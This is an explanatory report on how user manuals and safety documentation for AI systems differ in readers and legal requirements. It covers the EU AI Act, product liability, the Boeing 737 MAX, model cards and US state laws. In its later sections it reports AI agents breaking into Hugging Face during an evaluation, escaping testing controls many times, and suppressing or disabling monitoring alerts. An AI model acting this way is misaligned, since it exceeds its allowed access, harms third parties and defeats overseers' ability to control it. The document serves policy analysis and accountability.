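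Lawyers have complained that the final definition is vague. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from the law firm White & Case, lists it among several core concepts that are either undefined or raise as many questions as they answer. The complaint seems fair. The definition gives no indication of how common a behaviour must be before a provider ought to foresee it, and people use general-purpose assistants for so many things that a provider could foresee almost anything.

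Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must estimate and evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. A warning such as "Do not use this tool to reject applicants automatically" makes automatic rejection a misuse rather than a possible intended use, but the provider must still assess its risks if recruiters are likely to do it anyway. It is less certain what the provider must then do about those risks, because the clause requiring protective measures refers only to the risks of intended use, while paragraph 5 refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated.

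### Harms that a warning cannot reach

Some harms would remain even if every customer read every word.

Often the person harmed never sees the manual. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patient records and a summary omits an allergy, the patient is the one harmed, and may not know that the hospital uses AI. A warning in the manual can still help if it makes a doctor check the record. But the risk can't be justified by saying that an informed adult accepted it, because the warning went to the hospital and not to the patient who bears the risk.

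Some users intend to do harm. Mythos 5.1, for example, is very good at turning browser crashes into working attacks. A warning about this would alert a careful company, but a criminal would also learn from it that the model is worth trying. Refusals, filters and access checks can stop the criminal, or at least slow them down, and it takes testing to find out how well they work.

Sometimes a user understands a warning but cannot act on it. For example, a patient might use a chatbot to translate a prescription label from a language they don't read. "Check the translation" is sound advice, but the patient can't read the original label to check it. Children may have a related difficulty, since they can read a warning without understanding what it means for them. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

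Harm can also happen before or outside any customer's use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. No customer was operating the agents, so there was no user for a manual to warn. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with agents have sharpened the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing and before commercial release.

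### The duty to warn in product liability law

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. It includes a duty to warn people about dangers in a product that they could not otherwise be expected to know. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers software as well as physical goods, according to the final text on the Council of the European Union's website. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its labelling and instructions for use, among other things. A missing or confusing warning can therefore count towards a finding that the product is defective, even if the manufacturer was not at fault in the ordinary sense.

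According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The court judges the product by the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, not by its fitness for use. A manual mostly helps with fitness for use, so a manufacturer with an excellent manual could still lose the case.

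The other standard ways of passing risk to the user are also limited. Reasonably foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so saying that the model may act unpredictably is a weak defence. Contracts cannot exclude liability, so many clauses in terms of service have no effect. If an outsider exploits a security flaw that makes the product defective, the company still owes full compensation.

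Under the directive, a court can still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own negligence contributed to the damage, for example because they failed to install an update that would have prevented it. Someone who ignored a clear and workable warning might receive less for the same reason.

Safety documentation can matter in court. Injured people often know far less than the manufacturer about how a product works, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the company fails to comply, the courts presume that the product was defective. A company with good test records is in a much better position than one with only a manual to disclose.

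Several of the harms described above fall outside the directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. As ActuIA points out, it doesn't cover money that an agent loses, so customers would still bear those losses under JPMorgan's warning. Hugging Face couldn't claim for the break-in either, because it is a company.

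European politicians disagree about whether to fill these gaps. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. They disagree partly about the purpose of the AI Act, which obliges companies to prevent harm. Van Sparrentak also wants companies to pay when prevention fails, as the maker of an exploding phone charger would.

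### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has strict rules for manuals and safety assessments, but both failed in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these new airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, presents the results of the committee's 18-month investigation. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, have suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the rules.

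The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one. That sensor gave false readings on both flights. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, and neither crew could recover.

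The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. On 30 March 2016, senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the Flight Crew Operations Manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee found it unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

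Boeing's safety assessment had different faults. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. In 2013 its employees had planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not reassess the system or analyse what would happen if one or more of its parts failed. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

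The assessment also relied on pilots to correct any malfunction. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never shared this finding with the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and no rule required it to.

If Boeing had corrected only the manual, pilots would have known about MCAS and how to switch it off, which could have saved lives. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem. He told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. But even with a corrected manual, one faulty sensor could have triggered MCAS repeatedly, and each crew would have had to diagnose the problem in time, amid many other alarms. The FAA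 would still not have known about the missing failure analyses or the 10-second test.

If Boeing had instead corrected only the assessment, the FAA would have seen how much power MCAS had and how little it took to trigger it. The FAA might well have insisted on a second sensor, which would have made the aircraft much safer. But pilots would still have been flying with software they had never heard of, and if it had misfired for some other reason, they would have had to work out the cause in the air. Any part of the assessment that relied on the crew to step in would also have been wrong, because Boeing had taken the information they needed out of the pilots' manual.

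## Who reads each document, and what do they decide with it?

The FAA and 737 MAX pilots needed different facts about MCAS because they had different decisions to make. Documents about an AI model have a wider mix of readers, several of whom never use the model.

| Reader | Decision | Document that serves it | With only the other document |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | How to get a useful answer and whether to rely on it | User manual | Test results but no instructions |
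| Developer | How to build on the model and which failures to plan for | User manual first, then safety documentation | With only the manual, a working program that fails at an unknown rate |
| Deployer's purchasing and risk staff | Whether to buy, and what checks to add | Safety documentation | The seller's word on quality |
| Regulator | Whether the provider has followed the rules | Safety documentation | No view of the grounds for release |
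| Auditor | Whether the evidence supports the provider's claims | Safety documentation and the files behind it | Few claims to check and no evidence |
| Independent researcher | Which result to repeat and which test to run next | Safety documentation | No way to know what the provider has tested |
| Journalist | Whether a company's public claims match what it knows | Safety documentation and records of use | A description of the product |
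| Investor | Whether the risks justify the share price | Safety documentation and the prospectus | Features, but few of the risks that could cost the company money |
| Court | What the company knew and what it told people | Both | With only the manual, no record of what the company knew |

### People who use or run a system

Most end users need only the manual, because they can judge output such as a rewritten letter themselves. Test results matter more when users can't judge the answer, such as the dose of a medicine. Even then, a sentence on the help page about how often such answers are wrong would help them more than the full system card.

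People who run a tool every day often need more detail. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier to help find images of child sexual abuse. Platforms and investigators already match images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material, but this can't find new material. The classifier estimates whether a previously unidentified image shows abuse. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the model card that OpenAI published with the classifier. The group, which includes Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, writes that other developers of such classifiers publish no cards, so outsiders can't tell which tool works best.

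An operator of a classifier usually has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an image. A low threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures, which people then have to check. The card discusses in some detail this trade-off between recall, the share of abuse images the classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged images that show abuse. Operators can use such figures to set the threshold and decide when a person should check an image. They also need to know what mix of images OpenAI tested, because a platform scanning ordinary uploads will get many more false alarms for each real find than an investigator working through files already reported.

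The card also breaks the results down by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. An operator with only a manual would have no reason to suspect that the tool might miss nearly four in ten of those images. With the card, the operator could lower the threshold or send more borderline images to human reviewers. The test images may not match those in circulation. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap. When they wrote, the card had been out for only about a week, so it was too soon to know whether operators had changed anything because of it.

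### Buyers, and the label for American hospital software

A hospital's purchasing and risk staff decide whether to buy a system and how to supervise it. In a letter to the federal government, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a program that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that staff could double-book their slots. The University of California San Francisco reported that the program was biased and led to more double-booking for poor and marginalised patients than for others. To foresee this bias, a buyer needed to know what data the program had learned from and whether anyone had compared its effects on different groups of patients, which even a manual that fully explained the booking feature could leave out.

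Many hospitals lack this information. In August 2022 the department began asking California hospitals about the decision tools they had bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also said vendors often kept important details secret. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether bias remained.

From January 2025, a federal rule required vendors to supply some of these details. It applied to health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. If the software offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, the developer had to make available 31 facts about it, which ONC calls "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) outlines these facts, which include who built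 the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and its performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), end users had to be able to reach a plain-language version from the software. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

ONC has since abolished the requirement. Most of the new rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The change also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

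ONC mainly argued that hardly anyone used the labels. When it proposed the change in December 2025, it wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background for them, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one. It had also found no research showing the labels helped hospitals choose or use AI, and software companies had complained that rivals outside the certification programme did not have to provide them. ONC expected that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, it added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

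The government expects the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, to save $1.55 billion. This figure does not separate out the cost of the labels. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software developers, welcomed the rule in general terms without mentioning the labels.

Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some objected that ONC had the wrong reader in mind. The committee that approved a sepsis alert was more likely to study how the vendor had validated it than a clinician on a night shift, who was never likely to do so. The committee could also later compare the vendor's promises with what happened on the wards. The California Department of Justice also points out that the rule against discrimination requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age and similar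 factors. The labels listed some of these factors, so ONC is relying on a rule that becomes harder to follow without the labels.

ONC's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to remove it, and a committee can read a label in a meeting without leaving any public record. But its opponents haven't shown that people read the labels either. The Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies, collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90 percent rated transparency about AI as important. People who join such a group are more likely than most to say so, and they may value transparency without reading the labels. The coalition has also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand.

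From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to check what it receives.

### Model cards and downloads

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and most often left the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation empty. A risk team would need some of this missing information.

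The researchers also ran an experiment in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. They found a moderate correlation between adding these cards and a rise in weekly downloads. This suggests that cards influence which model people choose, but it doesn't show that anyone used them to judge safety. A detailed card may attract people simply because it makes a model look well maintained.

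Since then, cards have become nearly universal among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2 percent had fields about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which covers 100 cards from the same site, found that technical details were more complete than safety information.

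Chae and colleagues also looked for a link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation on safety and permitted use, but downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google, for example, wrote more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. If people who download models were demanding good safety information, popular models should have more of it. However, the researchers measured depth by counting keywords, so a long, vague warning could outscore a short, precise test report. The finding also doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, because adding a card could raise a model's downloads even if popular models don't generally have better cards.

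### Researchers

Independent researchers want to repeat a provider's tests to check the results, but many cards don't include enough detail to make this possible. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on statements such as "may generate harmful content" without describing the test, the failures or the attacks that caused them. Users can still take these statements as a general caution.

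Researchers also compare models and track how they change over time, so they need companies to report the same facts in the same way. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a US government report on holding AI developers accountable, describes how Meta stopped doing this. Meta's model card for the first LLaMA listed the sources of the training data and the share from each, including 67 percent from CCNet, a collection of web pages. For Llama 2, Meta described only a "new mix" of publicly available data. Nobody outside the company could then tell how the data had changed, or whether the change explained a difference in the models' behaviour.

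Researchers can also use safety documents to find missing tests. The California Department of Justice describes a 2019 study in *Science* of a program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The program was far less likely to choose Black patients because it used the cost of care as a measure of need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them even when they were just as ill. A user manual might say only that patients above a certain score should get extra help. If a safety document stated that the score predicts cost, a researcher could ask whether cost reflects need equally well in every group, and check whether anyone had tested this.

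If the document reports no such test, the provider may not have run one, or may have run one and kept the result private. NTIA notes that without a standard format, readers struggle to tell what a developer is deliberately concealing from what it doesn't know. A provider could resolve much of this uncertainty by listing the tests it considered but did not run.

### Regulators, auditors and journalists

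A regulator needs to know whether a company has filed the right papers and whether its claims are true. In 2024, for example, Texas reached a settlement with a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products. Marketing pages and a manual can show what a company claimed, but a regulator needs test records to show that the claim was false. An auditor examines those records in more detail, checking which version of the model the testers used, which trials they excluded and whether the published figure matches the raw results. Much of this information never appears in a system card.

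Journalists and campaigners often need records of how a system performed after its release, which even a perfect manual and an accurate report of pre-release tests would not contain. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to obtain records of the scheme. In Texas, Nonalgorithmic reports, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The records also showed that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the first three months without announcing it.

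### Courts

Courts usually see these documents after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. It also alleges that these assurances were misleading, that the company broke its own internal policies, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had already escaped. The complaint's opening paragraphs describe the assurances in general terms and do not quote a system card.

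The state also uses OpenAI's later publications against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites a November research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both came out after the break-in, so they can't show by themselves what OpenAI knew in July. They are more relevant to whether the danger continues, which matters because California wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices.

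OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

Companies might learn from the case to publish less. Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and liability as a major obstacle to openness, and a frank report on a weakness can end up in a complaint. But California mainly alleges a gap between OpenAI's promises and its conduct, which hiding the weakness would not have closed. OpenAI could have narrowed that gap by testing its models more safely or by promising less.

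### Investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. Shareholders may sue over what it contains or omits, so the company has a strong reason to be specific. Users of its products have less power to demand the same detail.

Ball (2026), in the AI documentation newsletter *This Week In AI Docs*, examined how much of this detail reaches users. Just before Anthropic went public in November 2026, Ball chose six risks from its prospectus that could affect a decision by a user, a parent or a business customer, then looked for each in Anthropic's help centre, privacy centre and research pages. A risk scored 2 if a page for users gave the same specific fact, 1 if users got a weaker version or the fact appeared only on a public research page, and 0 if it appeared only in the prospectus. One risk scored 2, four scored 1 and one scored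 0, for a total of 6 out of 12.

The risk that scored 2 was hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. Anthropic's help page explains it and tells users to check important advice. Parents get less detail. The help page on age limits describes systems for detecting users under 18, while the prospectus tells investors that some minors have got past them. Someone deciding whether a child's school laptop needs its own block would want to know that. Neither help page links to Anthropic's research post about four cybersecurity incidents, because both pages are older than the post.

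The total depends heavily on the choices of Ball, who picked the six risks and scored them alone. Another six might have produced a different result. A detailed research post earns the same single point as a vague help page, so the score measures how easily users will come across a fact more than whether Anthropic has published it. Ball doesn't list system cards among the pages checked, but including them would probably make little difference. A fact in a system card would presumably also earn 1 point, so the total could rise to 7 at most.

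Ball believes that AI companies disclose risks more specifically to people further from the harm. Six risks from one company can't establish a general pattern, but the page on age limits is a clear example, and Anthropic could fix that page with one sentence.

### Public, redacted and confidential versions

Companies withhold information for two main reasons. Some of it is valuable to competitors. In its report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, training method or details of how it built the dataset. Other information would help attackers. If a system card printed the exact prompts that had got past a model's cyber filters, researchers could use them to repeat the test, but criminals could also use them to get past the filters.

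A provider can deal with this by writing more than one version. NTIA recommends giving some information to everyone and reserving sensitive material for groups that can protect it, including governments. For the cyber filters, the public version could give the success rates, and the provider could show the prompts in confidence to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. The EU has a form for general-purpose models that specifies who receives each item.

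A redacted document is more useful than a summary in one respect: readers can see where text is missing and roughly how much, so they can ask why. But it is a poor substitute for the original when they have to investigate an incident. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of. Without those details, the state can't tell whether the same kind of fault kept recurring or there were many different ones.

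Secrecy also hurts buyers. The Californian hospitals that could not see how their tools worked were still responsible for the patients those tools affected. A vendor could show the test results to a hospital's risk staff under a confidentiality agreement, which would protect the vendor from competitors and mean the hospital didn't have to rely on the vendor's word.

### Can one document serve everyone?

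A common objection to system cards is that they try to address too many audiences to be useful to any of them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that long model cards and system cards are "incredibly important" but do not meet the needs of users or affected people. NTIA compares idiosyncratic technical documents to dense privacy notices, which place a heavy burden on consumers. ONC made a similar complaint regarding clinicians.

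The objection holds for any single document. Anthropic's 5.1 card has to serve biologists, security researchers and critics of the company's release decisions, and few people will read all of it. But a committee or a regulator may need a page that nobody else reads, so low readership is a reason to add shorter versions rather than delete that page. NTIA favours disclosures at several levels of detail, which could include a short standard label modelled on food nutrition labels.

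Companies have to update a short version whenever the full document changes, and they don't always keep even two documents consistent, as the differing accounts of who can use Mythos 5.1 show. A label can also leave out the most important number. If OpenAI had printed only an overall detection rate for its image classifier, the label would have been easy to read and compare, but operators would not have learned that the tool caught far fewer of the images tagged as Black.

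## What do laws demand of each document, and for what reasons?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use and to keep separate technical documentation for the authorities. California and New York have passed narrower laws on the most powerful models, and these deal almost entirely with safety documentation.

### High-risk systems in the EU

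*Article 13* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. Being concise may conflict with being complete, and the article does not rank the two. *Recital 72* (copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute) gives some guidance. Providers should write for the needs and likely knowledge of the intended deployers and, where appropriate, include examples of the system's limits. Lawmakers wanted the instructions because some AI systems are opaque and complex, and because deployers need help choosing a system as well as using it. A hospital, for example, should be able to tell from the instructions if a product does not suit it.

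The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Its readers are national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess some products before sale. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents.

| Subject | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Technical documentation (Annex IV) |
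|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The level to expect, the metrics, and what could change it | Accuracy overall and for specific groups, with a justification of the metrics |
| Tests | No reports | Procedures, test data, logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
| Data | Input specifications and relevant facts about the datasets, when appropriate | Where the data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it |
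| Design | What deployers need to interpret the output | The system's logic, key choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and trade-offs |
| Risks | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Sources of risk and unintended outcomes, with a detailed description of the risk management system |
| Human oversight | The measures in place | An assessment of the measures needed |
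| After sale | Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Changes to the system and the plan for monitoring it |

One line of Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metrics, and that justification can expose a weak product. Suppose 2 in 100 patients on a ward develop sepsis. An alert that never goes off would be useless but 98 percent accurate, because the other 98 patients don't develop sepsis. A provider that reported only accuracy would have to explain to the authority why this was a suitable measure. The hospital would get the figure and the name of the metric, without the explanation.

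The two documents overlap. Annex IV lists the instructions for use as one item in the technical documentation, so an authority receives the manual along with everything else. Article 13 requires the manual to include information that a prompting guide would leave out, such as tested accuracy and the dangers of foreseeable misuse. Article 9 puts such information last among protective measures, but it still has to be correct.

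Deployers mostly don't see the evidence behind the instructions. If the instructions state an accuracy of 95 percent, an employer using the system has to trust the figure, while an authority can look for the signed report that supports it. Even if every deployer finds an EU manual easy to use, it can therefore fail as a safety document by stating a false figure.

Deployers may also get less detail about how well the system works for different groups of people. Article 13 requires the manual to include figures for specific groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV doesn't set that condition for the group figures in the file, although its whole list applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". A provider whose tool works worse for one group, as OpenAI's image classifier does, might argue that the figure didn't belong in the manual, but it would have more trouble leaving the figure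 out of the file.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Other companies build products on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, so the Act has separate rules for the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's provider to keep technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must prepare other documents for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model. It must also publish a summary of the training content.

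Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* lists the minimum contents of the file for authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists those of the documents for downstream providers. Both lists include the model's intended tasks, usage policy, architecture, number of parameters and licence. Authorities also get the reasons for key design choices, the amount of training data, the methods for detecting bias in it, the computing power used for training, and the energy consumed. Downstream providers get more practical details, such as which software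 works with the model and the largest input it accepts.

Annex XII, the minimum list of what a model's provider must give to companies that build on the model, doesn't include test results. Suppose a small company uses someone else's model to build a tool that screens job applicants. Article 13 will require the company to state the tool's accuracy and known risks. The company would have to test the tool even if it had the model's scores, because those wouldn't show how well the tool ranks applicants. But without the provider's results, it may spend time discovering weaknesses that the provider already knows about. Article 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to share enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

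For models with systemic risk, Annex XI adds a second list of information for the authorities. It covers evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave), and, where applicable, how the parts of the system fit together.

### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with Article 53. Its *Model Documentation Form* covers the information in Annex XII and the first part of Annex XI. Each row has three boxes that show who receives the answer, and the recipients often get the same fact at different levels of precision.

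| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Computing power for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
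| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Providers should give downstream companies the items intended for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request the items intended for it, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. Everyone who receives the information under the Code must keep it confidential.

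A downstream company can also request further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a signatory must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. Signatories must update the form when the facts change and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. If a provider rewrote its documents after an accident, investigators could still request the earlier version.

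The recommended answers are only 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons behind the main choices. Even so, the AI Office can get facts that the public often can't, such as the parameter count, which Anthropic has not disclosed for Fable 5.

The form has no field for evaluation results. The Code covers them in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, signatories also send the AI Office a separate Safety and Security Model Report on the model's severe risks, the safeguards against them, and why the remaining risk is considered acceptable. The provider of a less capable model could complete the whole form without giving any test scores, although Article 53 requires the provider to include evaluation results in the file it keeps.

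### When the EU duties apply

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that providers of older models have until 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not punish anyone in the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, since 2 August 2026 the office can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The office prefers to start with technical discussions and says it may use these powers when talks are not enough.

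Downstream providers can now also report a model's provider to the European Commission for breaking the rules, which could include withholding the documents they need (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

The duties for high-risk systems come later because the EU amended the Act in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The original deadline for the first group was 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect six days earlier, on 27 July 2026.

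Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching rules, so companies wanted to see the standards before preparing their files. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the two standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Act does not require either document for a high-risk system until December 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well these documents will work.

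### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. The governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower" and very light-touch.

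Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased model weights, use outside assessors and respond to incidents. They have to review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also requires them to do what the framework says.

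This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A biased hiring tool, which the EU treats as high-risk, would fall far outside this definition.

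SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model. Every covered developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this could appear in a user manual. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

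Developers give other information to the state in confidence. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All developers under the law must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

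The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. An event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, without casualties or catastrophic damage, would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer in this way.

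New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor first signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's SB 53, including its definitions and its requirements for a framework and a transparency report. However, New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that is not in SB 53. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

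New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator, renew it at least every two years, and help pay for the office's work. The statement contains no information about the model, but it lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so the state knows whom to call after an incident.

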